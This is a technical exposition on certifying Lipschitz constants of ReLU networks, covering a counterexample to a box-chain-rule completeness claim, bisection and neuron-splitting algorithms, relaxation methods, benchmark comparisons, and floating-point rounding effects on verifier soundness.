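In the zero network both neurons have their kinks at the same point, a coincidence that general position rules out. For neuron i, let Hᵢ be the set of inputs at which its weighted sum is 0. A ReLU network with n inputs is in general position if, for every set of m neurons, the intersection of their sets Hᵢ is a finite union of polytopes of dimension n − m. If m is greater than n, the intersection must be empty.

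With two inputs and one hidden layer, the sets Hᵢ are straight lines. The network is in general position if no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. With one input, general position means that no two neurons have their kinks at the same x. In later layers the lines become bent, because a neuron's weighted sum already has kinks.

Jordan and Dimakis proved that the networks violating this condition have measure zero among all networks of a given architecture. Their proof adds the neurons one at a time. A new neuron violates the condition only if its kink contains one of finitely many existing intersections, and almost any change to its bias prevents that. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + b) is in general position for every b except 0.

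"Almost every" refers to networks whose weights and biases can all vary freely. Without biases, every kink in the first layer passes through the origin, so a network with two inputs and three or more neurons in that layer is never in general position.

Zhou and colleagues state in Lemma 4.18 that, for a network in general position, the Clarke gradient, the box derivative and the result of the box chain rule are equal at every point. They conclude in Theorem 4.19 that a program can compute the Lipschitz constant of such a network to any accuracy, which is the completeness claim for ReLU networks.

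### A test with two neurons

The following network has two inputs, one hidden layer and two neurons:

N(x, y) = ReLU(x + 10) + ReLU(y − x).

Its kinks lie on the lines x = −10 and y = x. The lines are not parallel and meet at one point, (−10, −10), so the network is in general position. On the square [−1, 1]² the first neuron is always active, which gives

N(x, y) = x + 10 + max(0, y − x) = 10 + max(x, y).

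If each input changes by at most ε, their maximum also changes by at most ε, so its Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is 1.

The gradient is (1, 0) below the diagonal, where x > y, and (0, 1) above it. On the diagonal, the Clarke gradient is the segment between these two points, which consists of all pairs (1 − s, s) with s in [0, 1]. Every such pair has norm (1 − s) + s = 1.

Now apply the box chain rule to a box that meets the diagonal. The weighted sum y − x can be 0 there, so the second neuron has the slopes [0, 1]. The output weights are (1, 1), and the rows of the first weight matrix are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The product is

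```
slope in x:  1·1 + [0, 1]·(−1) = [0, 1]
slope in y:  1·0 + [0, 1]·1    = [0, 1]
```

The result is the whole square [0, 1] × [0, 1]. Its norm is [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2], so the bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2 instead of 1. The calculation is the same for a box of width 0.000001 and for the single point (0, 0), so splitting never brings the bound below 2. A search for the largest slope on [−1, 1]² ends with the interval [1, 2], which contains the true value, as soundness requires, but doesn't converge to it.

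A looser slope bound also gives a smaller certified radius. Suppose a rival class has the constant output 9.4, so the lead at (0, 0) is 0.6. With L = 1, the certified radius is 0.6, which is the true radius because the lead reaches zero at (−0.6, −0.6). With L = 2, the certified radius is only 0.3.

The example contradicts both the lemma and the theorem. At (0, 0) the Clarke gradient is a segment and the box derivative is a square, so the lemma's equality fails even without the chain rule. The 2023 journal version contains the same lemma as Zhou and colleagues' preprint, and its online text had no correction in October 2024.

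If each weight and bias changes by up to 0.01 in either direction, the two kinks still cross at a single point, the second still passes through [−1, 1]², and the first neuron stays active there. The true Lipschitz constant stays below 1.1, while the box bound stays above 1.9. These networks form a set of positive measure among all networks with two inputs and two neurons, so the claim also fails as a statement about almost all networks.

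The loss can grow with the number of inputs. The function max(x₁, …, xₙ), which a ReLU network can compute, has Lipschitz constant 1. Where all n inputs are equal, its Clarke gradient contains each of the n unit vectors (1, 0, …, 0), …, (0, …, 0, 1), and the smallest box around them is [0, 1]ⁿ, with norm n. This is the worst case for a smallest box, because the slope in any single input cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant.

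### Where the proof breaks

Zhou and colleagues derive their lemma from Theorem 2 of Jordan and Dimakis. That theorem also concerns a chain rule with sets of slopes, but it does not use boxes. For each neuron at its kink, the rule uses the same number from [0, 1] in every coordinate of the gradient, and it collects the results of all possible choices of these numbers. In the test network, choosing s for the second neuron gives (1 − s, s), and all choices together give exactly the segment.

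The box rule drops the link between the coordinates. It records that the slopes in x and y can each be 1, but not that these require different values of s. The corner (1, 1) of the square would need the same neuron to be off for x and on for y. The gap in the proof is therefore the step from Jordan and Dimakis's sets to boxes. General position doesn't close this gap, because it removes coincidences between different neurons, and here a single neuron affects the slopes in both inputs.

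Jordan and Dimakis prove that, in general position, if a point lies on the kinks of exactly k neurons, then each of the 2ᵏ on/off patterns of those neurons occurs in some region that touches the point. The proof is by induction. Without the neuron in the deepest layer, the other k − 1 neurons give 2ᵏ⁻¹ regions, and the kink of the omitted neuron cuts each region in two. Every pattern therefore contributes a gradient that occurs nearby, and giving a neuron a slope strictly between 0 and 1 at its kink produces a weighted average of such gradients. In the zero network, by contrast, the pattern "first neuron on, second neuron off" occurs nowhere, but the chain rule still includes it.

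For networks with several hidden layers, Theorem 2 itself needs a small repair. Consider

N(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − 2·ReLU(x)).

A feedforward network can compute this function on a bounded region if always-active neurons carry y and ReLU(x) forward. Let s and t be the slopes chosen at (0, 0) for ReLU(x) and for the outer ReLU. The gradient is (s − 2st, t). Setting s and t to 0 or 1 gives the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The Clarke gradient is their convex hull, so it contains (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1). No choice of slopes gives this point, because its second coordinate requires t = 0.5, which makes the first coordinate 0 for every s.

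The theorem becomes correct if we take the convex hull of the chain rule's results. The largest norm stays the same (2 in the example, at the corner (−1, 1)), so Jordan and Dimakis's formula for the Lipschitz constant is still correct.

### Where boxes are still exact

The claim about general position is correct for a network with one input and one hidden layer. The slope is a sum with one term per neuron, and at any x at most one neuron is at its kink. So at most one term is an interval, and adding ordinary numbers to it doesn't loosen the bound.

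With one hidden layer and several inputs, the chain rule gives the smallest box around the Clarke gradient, since each neuron's slope appears only once in each coordinate. The norm of this box is exact if one of the nearby gradients has the largest absolute value in every coordinate. In the earlier two-class network, where each neuron depends on only one input, the lead is 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). At the origin the box is [0, 2] × [−1, 0], with norm at most 3, and the gradient (2, −1) attains this bound. In the test network the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neither has the largest absolute value in both coordinates.

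One input is not enough for exactness once a network has two hidden layers. The result can then depend on the order in which the program multiplies the matrices, because a product of interval matrices is not associative. Both networks in the table are in general position:

| Network | True slopes at 0 | Multiplying from the input | Multiplying from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(x) + 1) − ReLU(ReLU(x) + 2) | 0 | [−1, 1] | 0 |
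| ReLU(2·ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1.5) − 0.5) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |

The first network always outputs −1, and its paths split after the kink. Multiplying from the input sends the interval [0, 1] along both paths and then subtracts the copies as if they were independent. Multiplying from the output combines the two paths into 1 − 1 = 0 before reaching the interval, so the interval is multiplied by 0. In the second network, which computes ReLU(x), the paths join before the kink, so multiplying from the input is exact. If a network's paths split both before and after the kink, both orders can be inexact.

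### Keeping the coordinates linked

Convex sets solve the problem in the test network. With them, Clarke's chain rule gives all products of (1, s) with the first weight matrix, which are again the pairs (1 − s, s). Zhou and colleagues point out that convex sets are more accurate than boxes but require the program to compute convex hulls. They chose boxes for efficiency, believing that networks in general position would lose no accuracy.

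LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's exact method, keeps the link by using one variable per neuron. The variable a is 1 if the neuron's weighted sum is positive, 0 if it is negative, and either value if the sum is 0. The optimisation problem multiplies the slope from the later layers by a, and the same a appears in the formula for every input. For the test network this gives (1 − a, a), whose norm is 1 for both values of a. Keeping the link requires a whole-number variable for every neuron whose weighted sum can change sign in the region.

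Linear bounds are a compromise. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) encloses Clarke gradients between linear functions instead of constants. Its chain rule runs backwards from the output. At each neuron it multiplies the slope p from the later layers by the neuron's own slope d. If the neuron's sign is fixed on the box, d is 0 or 1 and the product is already linear in p. Otherwise both factors may vary. Suppose p lies in [−1, 1] and d in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds the product d·p by [−1, 1] whatever p is, while the linear bounds

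(p − 1)/2 ≤ d·p ≤ (p + 1)/2

follow p, and limit the product to [0, 1] when p = 1.

On the test network, linear bounds give the exact norm only if the program adds the gradient's coordinates before computing a range for each. Let q be the product at the second neuron, which lies in [0, 1]. The gradient is (1 − q, q). If the program adds the two coordinates as formulas in q, it gets the exact norm, 1. If it first computes a range for each coordinate, it gets the square [0, 1] × [0, 1] again, and therefore the bound of 2.

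## How does repeated bisection compute the Lipschitz constant?

The box chain rule bounds the slopes on one box, but the bound is usually loose when the box is large. To find the Lipschitz constant over a whole region, Zhou and colleagues cut the region into smaller and smaller boxes and discard those that cannot contain the steepest slope. The resulting enclosure always contains the true constant. Its tightness depends on the slope bound, and the running time depends mostly on the number of inputs.

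### The algorithm

For a box b, let f(b) be the interval that the box chain rule gives for the norm of the slopes on b. The algorithm needs f, a region X made of finitely many boxes, a target width δ, and limits on the number of rounds and boxes. It then works as follows:

```
start with the boxes that make up X
repeat
  1. compute f(b) for every box b
  2. low  = the largest lower end of these intervals
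     high = the largest upper end
  3. discard every box whose upper end is below low
  4. stop if high − low ≤ δ, or if a limit on rounds or boxes
     leaves no room for another bisection
  5. cut every remaining box in half along every input
return [low, high] and the remaining boxes
```

Step 3 is safe because the slopes in some other box all have norm at least `low`, so a box whose upper end is below `low` cannot contain the maximum.

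Consider the network

N(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1), for x in [−1, 3].

Its slope is 0 for x < 0, 2 between 0 and 1, and −1 for x > 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. In the first round the only box is [−1, 3], where both neurons can be on or off. The slope bound is 2·[0, 1] − 3·[0, 1] = [−3, 2], and the absolute values lie in [0, 3]. The full run takes five rounds:

| Round | Width of each box | Boxes evaluated | Enclosure of L | Boxes kept |
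|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | [0, 3] | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | [0, 3] | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | [1, 3] | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | [1, 2] | 7 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 14 | [2, 2] | 6 |

The lower end rises to 1 in round 3, because both neurons are on throughout [2, 3] and the slope there is exactly −1. The upper end stays at 3 as long as some box touches both kinks, because the chain rule then allows the second neuron to be on while the first is off. The box [0, 1] still touches both in round 3, but no box does in round 4, so the upper end falls to 2. Round 4 is also when the algorithm first discards a box, [−1, −0.5], where the slope is 0. In round 5 the boxes [0.25, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.75] lie strictly between the kinks and have slope exactly 2, so the lower end rises to 2 and equals the upper end.

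The six boxes left at the end cover [−0.25, 1.25]. They enclose the set where the network is steepest, which is [0, 1].

### Why every enclosure is correct

Let L be the largest slope norm on X, counting every element of the Clarke gradient at a kink. L lies in [low, high] after every round, for two reasons.

First, low ≤ L. Each interval f(b) contains the norms of the slopes that occur on b, so its lower end is at most the smallest of these norms, and therefore at most L.

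Second, high ≥ L. Let x* be a point where some slope has norm L. The box containing x* has an upper end of at least L, and low is at most L, so step 3 never discards this box. After bisection, one of the smaller boxes contains x*, and the same argument applies to it.

The argument holds in every round for any network with a sound slope bound. We can therefore stop the algorithm at any time and use the current value of high to certify a radius. In the example, a lead of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.2 after round 1 and 0.3 after round 4, provided the ball stays inside [−1, 3]. The limit on rounds guarantees that the algorithm stops even if the ends never meet.

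### What the bounds converge to

Zhou and colleagues prove that their algorithm is complete in the limit for any Scott-continuous f. At a single point x, the value f({x}) is an interval [lo(x), hi(x)]. As the allowed numbers of rounds and boxes grow and δ goes to 0, low converges to the supremum of lo over X, and high converges to the maximum of hi over X.

The proof uses semicontinuity and compactness. Scott continuity makes hi upper semicontinuous, so it can jump up at a point but not down. In the example, hi is 0 to the left of 0 and jumps to 2 at 0. An upper semicontinuous function on a compact region attains its maximum, H.

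Because f preserves limits, for any margin ε > 0 every point x has a small box around it on which the upper end of f is at most hi(x) + ε, and so at most H + ε. Since X is compact, finitely many of these boxes cover it. After enough bisections, every box in the search fits inside one of them, so high ≤ H + ε by monotonicity.

For the lower end, there is a point x where lo(x) is within ε of the supremum. Small enough boxes around x have lower ends within 2ε of the supremum, so low gets at least that close. If the algorithm has already discarded the box containing x, then low was greater than that box's upper end, and so greater than lo(x).

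The theorem is about the interval function f, not directly about the network. If every activation function is continuously differentiable, lo(x) and hi(x) both equal the norm of the gradient at x, and the enclosure shrinks to the true Lipschitz constant.

For a ReLU network in general position, lo and hi agree everywhere except at the kinks, which have measure zero, so the lower end always converges to the true constant. The upper end, which certificates depend on, can stay too high. For the network that computes 10 + max(x, y), the enclosure stays at [1, 2]. The search theorem is correct, and the error in the claim about general position comes entirely from the slope bound.

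A kink on the edge of the region can also leave a gap, even if the slope bound is exact. For ReLU on [−1, 0], the Clarke gradient at 0 is [0, 1], because it includes the slope 1 from outside the region. The enclosure stays at [0, 1], although ReLU is constant on [−1, 0]. Enlarging the region to [−1, 0.1] closes the gap and gives [1, 1], which is correct for the larger region.

### Why the maximum is computable

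Zhou and colleagues use effectively given domains to prove that a program can compute the maximum. Such a domain has a numbered basis b₀, b₁, b₂, … for which a program can list all pairs with bᵢ ≪ bⱼ. Boxes with rational corners meet this condition because a program can check bᵢ ≪ bⱼ by comparing fractions.

An element of the domain is computable if a program can list all the basis elements way below it. A real number is thus computable if a program can list all the rational intervals that contain it in their interior.

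The maximisation takes the function f as input. The approximations to f are step functions, which are finite tables with entries such as "on every box in the interior of [0, 1], the slope norm lies in [1, 3]". All the numbers in these tables are fractions. To confirm that the maximum of such a function lies strictly between 1.9 and 2.1, the program runs the bisection until low is above 1.9 and high is below 2.1. Completeness guarantees that this happens after finitely many rounds if the maximum does lie in that range. Otherwise the program may run forever, which is allowed because computability only requires it to confirm true statements.

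The theorem holds for a fixed region made of finitely many boxes with rational corners. The program cannot take the region as a second input and approximate it, because the maximum is not monotone in the region. For ReLU, the maximum is [1, 1] on [−1, 1] but [0, 1] on the smaller region [−1, 0], so a more precise description of the region can give a less precise result.

### Why completeness gives no running time

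Compactness guarantees that finitely many small boxes cover the region, but it sets no limit on how many. We can see the effect by moving the second kink of the example from 1 to a point w > 0:

N(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − w).

The lower end reaches 2 only when some box fits strictly between 0 and w. For w = 1 this takes 4 bisections, for w = 0.001 it takes 13, and for w = 10⁻⁹ it takes 33. Because w can be as small as we like, no fixed number of bisections is enough for every network with one input and two neurons.

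Moore's theorem applies to the slope bound if the network's activation functions are smooth and have Lipschitz slopes, as tanh does. The error then shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the boxes. The constant of proportionality depends on the weights and can be very large.

### How the work grows

Each bisection halves a box along all n inputs, splitting it into 2ⁿ boxes, or 1,024 for 10 inputs. With 10 inputs, three bisections produce more than a billion boxes if the algorithm discards none, and each is still an eighth as wide as the original. Zhou and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10 inputs under favourable conditions.

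Discarding boxes has a limited effect on ReLU networks. Their slope is constant on each linear piece, so the search keeps every box inside the steepest piece in every round. The number of remaining boxes grows exponentially until the lower and upper bounds meet or the search reaches its limit.

Depth and width increase the running time much less. To test depth, Zhou and colleagues timed their implementation, lipDT, on random networks with 4 inputs and between 1 and 10 hidden layers of 10 neurons each. To test width, they used networks with 2 inputs and one hidden layer of between 2 and 1,024 neurons. The time grew almost linearly in both cases.

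These tests mainly measure the work per box. In the width test, the number of bisections was the same for every network, and in the depth test, the region had a radius of only 0.001, so it probably contained few kinks. On a larger region, a wider or deeper network can have more linear pieces, and narrower ones, so it may need more bisections.

Two methods reduce the work. The first is to process boxes in parallel, which is possible because the chain rule treats each box separately. The second, influence analysis, uses the slopes to choose which inputs to bisect, but it works only for differentiable networks and may locate the steepest points less precisely.

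### Networks fitted to eleven points

The method is most useful for low-dimensional problems. Zhou and colleagues used it to study benign overfitting, in which a network with far more parameters than data points fits the data exactly but still behaves well between the points. They trained ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer of 3 to 3,000 neurons on eleven points in [−5, 5], each for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data). The box chain rule is exact for such networks unless kinks of different neurons coincide, so the enclosures converge to the true constant apart from those cases.

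The Lipschitz constant was largest at a width of 21 neurons. At 42 neurons, the networks began to pass through all eleven data points. From there the constant stayed near 4, and beyond a width of about 125 it barely changed. It could not fall much lower, because the line between the third and fourth points has a slope of about 4, and any function through both points must be at least that steep somewhere between them. A network with 3,000 neurons was therefore hardly steeper than it had to be to fit the data.

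The same study tested CLEVER, which estimates the largest gradient from random samples. Its estimates were about 1% too low on average. But for the network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER gave about 127 at epoch 251 of training, although it stayed below 4 at all the other epochs in the plot. lipDT's enclosure at epoch 251 was an extremely narrow interval around 2.4456, which showed that CLEVER's estimate was wrong. Without the enclosure, the spike could have been real, because training is random and might have made the network that steep for a moment.

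CLEVER's value was about 52 times too large. The gradients it samples cannot exceed the true constant, so the error presumably came from the statistical extrapolation. An overestimate like this still gives a valid certificate, but the usual 1% underestimates may not.

### Splitting on neurons

Bisection cuts boxes at their midpoints, regardless of where the kinks are. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) cuts along the kinks instead. It first marks each neuron as on, off or undecided over the region. It then repeatedly takes the piece with the largest slope bound and picks an undecided neuron from the first layer that has one. All earlier layers are linear on this piece, so the neuron's kink is a flat surface that cuts the piece in two. It uses linear programming to check whether each part contains any points and which other neurons are now decided.

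In the example, the first piece is again [−1, 3], with the bound 3. Cutting at x = 0 gives a left piece where both neurons are off and the slope is 0, and a right piece where the first neuron is on. On the right piece, the slope lies in 2 − [0, 3] = [−1, 2], so the bound is 2. Cutting the right piece at x = 1 gives two pieces with the exact slopes 2 and −1. The largest remaining bound, 2, belongs to a piece without undecided neurons, so the method ends with L = 2. It evaluates 5 pieces, compared with 29 boxes for bisection.

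On a piece without undecided neurons, the slope is a single matrix, so the bound on the Lipschitz constant is exact. Splitting on neurons therefore also gives the exact value 1 for the network 10 + max(x, y), once it has cut the region along the diagonal. Every cut decides at least one neuron, so the method terminates. It creates at most 2p − 1 subproblems if the region contains p linear pieces, but p can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

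Bhowmick and colleagues computed the exact constant of a network with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons on the box [0, 0.1]¹⁰. In the maximum norm, their method gave a first bound of 272.4 after 0.2 seconds and the exact value, 39.1, after 60 seconds. The linear-programming solver has a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, so it may occasionally accept a piece that contains no points, which can only make the reported constant too large.

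Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP leaves the choice of neuron states to a mixed-integer solver. They tested it on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. On regions of size 0.1, it took 69 seconds on average. Bisection could not make a single cut with so many inputs. LipMIP's difficulty comes mainly from the undecided neurons, and these networks have at most 60.

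The exact values also show how inaccurate faster methods can be. On the same digit networks, the average errors were:

| Method | Type of result | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact | 69 | 0% |
| LipMIP with whole-number variables relaxed to fractions | upper bound | 0.2 | +39% |
| FastLip, based on interval arithmetic | upper bound | 0.002 | +63% |
| Product of the layers' norms | upper bound | under 0.001 | +213% |
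| CLEVER | estimate | 21 | −37% |

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026), the newest exact method, extends neuron splitting to any continuous activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, including GroupSort, which sorts small groups of neurons by value. Its results matched LipBaB's published constants for four ReLU networks to more than 10 decimal places.

The running time of exact computation is unpredictable. For a network with 13 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 16 and 8 ReLU neurons, computing the exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant over the whole input space took almost 11 hours. With GroupSort activations in place of ReLU, the computation had not finished after 24 hours. For a network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 neurons, it took about 6 minutes with GroupSort but had not finished after 12 hours with ReLU.

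A smaller region helps a great deal. For this GroupSort network, Splittgerber measured:

| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.1, 0.1] | 3.32 | 5.1 |
| [−0.2, 0.2] | 3.61 | 40.4 |
| [−0.4, 0.4] | 4.12 | 136 |
| [−1, 1] | 4.23 | 365 |
| unlimited | 4.23 | 377 |

Gradients sampled at ordinary points give a valid lower bound to start from. In one test, starting with a bound from 5 million grid points greatly reduced the number of stored pieces. The number of rounds stayed the same, because the method always splits the piece with the largest upper bound, whatever the lower bound is.

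Bisection applies to tanh and sigmoid, unlike splitting on neurons, which requires activation functions with finitely many linear pieces. For networks with few inputs and smooth activations, bisection converges to the true constant. Zhou and colleagues suggest power electronics, analogue-to-digital converters and solving partial differential equations as areas that use such small networks.

### Relaxing the problem

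For larger networks, even approximating the constant is hard in the worst case, so practical methods compute only an upper bound. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* combines the linear bounds on Clarke gradients with splitting on neurons. It splits first on the neurons where the gap between the linear bounds is estimated to affect the result most.

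Tests on networks with 16 inputs and growing width show where the exact methods stop being useful. The values are upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm, and smaller is better:

| Method | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer | 128 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' norms | 24.31 | 33.02 | 49.39 |
| LipMIP, limit 1,000 seconds | 12.13 (exact) | 102.64 | 456.89 |
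| LipBaB, about 60 seconds | 12.13 (exact) | 30.59 | 73.71 |
| Linear bounds, no splitting, about 7 seconds | 12.28 | 17.45 | 35.66 |
| Linear bounds with splitting, up to 60 seconds | not listed here | 16.30 | 28.69 |

At 32 neurons per layer, linear bounds without splitting are only about 1% above the exact Lipschitz constant. At 128, LipMIP's bound after 1,000 seconds is nine times as large as the product of the layers' norms, which takes almost no time to compute. An exact method stopped early can therefore give a valid bound that is too loose to be useful.

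Linear bounds also work for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image. For a six-layer network trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the average bound was about 25,100 after 137 seconds, compared with 87 million for the product of the norms. The certified radius is still tiny, however. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the predicted class leads by 10, the formula m/(2L) gives a radius of about 0.0002, a twentieth of the difference between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

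The best-known relaxation for the Euclidean norm is LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. It assumes only that each neuron's average slope between any two inputs lies in a given interval, such as [0, 1], and combines these conditions into one large matrix inequality. For Splittgerber's GroupSort network with two layers of 24 neurons, a version of LipSDP gave 4.70 in about 0.01 seconds, only 11% above the exact 4.23. But on the ReLU network that took almost 11 hours, LipSDP's "network" variant gave 5,895, which is not an upper bound because the exact constant was 10,802. The error was found only by computing the exact constant.

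Solving LipSDP's matrix inequality takes a great deal of computation for deep networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) replaces it with a sequence of small problems, one per layer, so that the computation grows linearly with depth. It also adapts the slope intervals to the input region. It uses the earlier layers to bound how fast a neuron's weighted sum can change, and therefore how far the sum can move from its value at the centre of the region. For example, if the weighted sum of a tanh neuron stays between 1 and 2, its slope lies between 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1. In the paper's experiments on very small regions, the Lipschitz bounds came close to the norm of the gradient at the centre.

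A Euclidean bound is less useful for certificates in the maximum norm. A change of size ε in each of n inputs has Euclidean length √n·ε, so we must multiply the Euclidean constant by √n. For a 784-pixel image, this makes the certified radius 28 times smaller.

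## Do the guarantees survive floating-point arithmetic?

The soundness proofs for interval bounds assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round most results. If a verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, its certificate is still correct for the ideal network, which computes with real numbers. The deployed network also rounds, so a certificate for it has to cover its rounding errors too.

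### How rounding changes a sum

A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits, and an exponent that sets its size. The 32-bit format has 24 significant digits and the 64-bit format has 53. After each operation, the computer normally rounds the exact result to the nearest number in the format. The relative error is at most 2⁻²⁴ (about 6·10⁻⁸) in 32 bits and 2⁻⁵³ (about 10⁻¹⁶) in 64 bits, except for results that are extremely large or extremely close to 0. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine-learning libraries, typically use 32 bits by default, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

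A rounded sum can depend on the order of its terms. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give an example in 64-bit arithmetic:

```
(10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰ = 0
(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020 = 2020
```

Near 10²⁰, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 2020 to 10²⁰ has no effect. If the large numbers cancel before 2020 is added, the result keeps the 2020.

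A neuron with hundreds of inputs adds hundreds of terms, in an order that may vary between machines and programs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compared five ways PyTorch can compute the same convolutional layers, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors (GPUs). The outputs usually differed slightly after the first layer. The same weights can therefore give several slightly different functions, and ONNX, a common file format for networks, doesn't record enough detail to determine which of them will run.

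### Outward rounding

Outward rounding rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. With two decimal places, 1/3 becomes [0.33, 0.34]. Multiplying by 3 gives [0.99, 1.02], which contains the true value 1. Ordinary rounding gives 0.33 and then 0.99, with no sign of the error.

The induction proof for interval bound propagation then needs only one more step. The exact interval for a neuron contains all its possible values, and outward rounding can only enlarge that interval. The same argument covers the slope bounds and the bisection search.

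With a fixed number of digits, outward rounding keeps a method sound but not complete in the limit. As with the fixed margin in the earlier convergence test, smaller input boxes eventually stop giving tighter bounds. Arbitrary-precision interval arithmetic avoids this by letting the program use more digits. Zhou and colleagues use MPFI, a library that represents a real number by a sequence of intervals that shrink as the precision increases. At a precision of 10, it encloses the number e in [2.718281828, 2.718281829]. To get arbitrarily close to the true Lipschitz constant, the program has to use both smaller boxes and more digits.

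### A test where two kinks meet

Zhou and colleagues compared their program, lipDT, with five other tools on a random ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. They analysed the first output on a square of radius 10⁻⁷ around the point where the two kinks cross, near (−4.832, −7.364). Rounded to four decimals, the network is:

```
z₁ = −0.5323·x₁ + 0.2982·x₂ − 0.3763
z₂ = −0.4368·x₁ + 0.1963·x₂ − 0.6648
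N  = −0.3885·ReLU(z₁) + 0.4448·ReLU(z₂)
```

The kinks cut the square into four parts, and the gradient is constant on each. Where only the first neuron is active, it is −0.3885·(−0.5323, 0.2982) = (0.2068, −0.1159), and the absolute values add up to 0.3227. The same calculation for the other parts gives:

| Active neurons | Gradient | Slope norm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | (0.2068, −0.1159) | 0.3227 |
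| Second only | (−0.1943, 0.0873) | 0.2816 |
| Both | (0.0126, −0.0285) | 0.0411 |

The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.3227. Where both neurons are active, their contributions nearly cancel. Most of the tools returned a value from one of these rows:

| Tool | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| lipDT | 0.3227 | 0% |
| LipMIP, ZLip and FastLip | 0.0411 | −87% |
| CLEVER | 0.2816 | −13% |
| SeqLip | 0.2130 | −34% |

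LipMIP, ZLip (also by Jordan and Dimakis) and FastLip are sound in theory. CLEVER and SeqLip give estimates without a guarantee.

lipDT's first enclosure was [0, 0.3227], and after five bisections both ends were 0.3227. The lower end took longer because a small box first had to fit inside the part where only the first neuron is active, a narrow wedge that covers about 1.4% of the square. The upper end was correct from the start because the steepest gradient has the largest absolute value in both coordinates, in which case a box of slopes gives the exact norm. The experiment therefore couldn't reveal the error in the claim about networks in general position.

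Rounding the square's centre to 32 bits would explain the value 0.0411. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 4.8·10⁻⁷ apart, and rounding moves each coordinate of this centre by about 2.1·10⁻⁷, more than twice the radius of the square. Both neurons are active everywhere on the shifted square, so the network's Lipschitz constant there is 0.0411. The three tools may have correctly computed the constant for this shifted square instead of the original one. Zhou and colleagues don't state which precision the tools used, so this is a conjecture, but it fits their next result. When they increased the radius from 10⁻⁷ to 1 around the same centre, the three tools eventually agreed with lipDT.

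CLEVER's result matches the part where only the second neuron is active. Its random samples apparently missed the wedge with the steepest slope.

If N were the lead of one class over another, dividing it by 0.0411 instead of 0.3227 would give a radius almost eight times too large. But the constant is valid only inside the square, so the certified radius cannot exceed 10⁻⁷. The error can therefore produce a false certificate only if the lead is below about 3·10⁻⁸.

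### A test on handwritten digits

Zhou and colleagues also tested the tools on a network that reads handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons, and outputs for the digits 1 and 7. This time they chose a region of radius 0.001 away from the point where the kinks meet, because bisection is infeasible with so many inputs. lipDT found the constant without bisecting:

| Tool | Result | Error |
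|---|---|---|
| lipDT | 0.3481534327 | 0% |
| ZLip and FastLip | 0.3481534123 | −0.00000585% |
| LipMIP | 0.3481534055 | −0.00000780% |
| CLEVER | 0.3481535316 | +0.0000284% |
| SeqLip | 0.6704673237 | +93% |

The errors of ZLip, FastLip and LipMIP are about as large as one or two rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding changes the slope only slightly away from the kinks, but near a kink it can change which neurons count as active and make the slope jump. Increasing the three tools' results by one millionth would make them valid upper bounds for the digit network, but for the two-neuron network the results would have to be almost eight times as large.

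The two tests don't show how common large errors are. Zhou and colleagues placed the tiny square exactly where the kinks cross, and its radius was smaller than the spacing between 32-bit numbers there. An ordinary input is unlikely to meet both conditions. But an attacker who can choose the input or the weights can look for such cases.

### The ideal network and the deployed one

lipDT encloses the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network. Even a perfectly sound enclosure of this kind can miss what a deployed network computes. In the earlier sum, outward rounding gives:

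```
(10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰:  [10²⁰, 10²⁰ + 16384] − 10²⁰ = [0, 16384]
(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020:  [0, 0] + 2020 = [2020, 2020]
```

Both intervals contain the ideal value 2020. But if the verifier cancels the large numbers first and the deployed network adds 2020 first, the network returns 0, which lies outside the verifier's interval [2020, 2020]. Using more digits in the verifier doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around 2020.

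Outward rounding covers the deployed network if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and format, because rounding to the nearest number always gives a result between rounding down and rounding up. Some verifiers use this approach. Jia and Rinard point out that faster convolution algorithms or lower-precision hardware can invalidate the guarantee, and they recommend that developers state which implementations their verifier covers.

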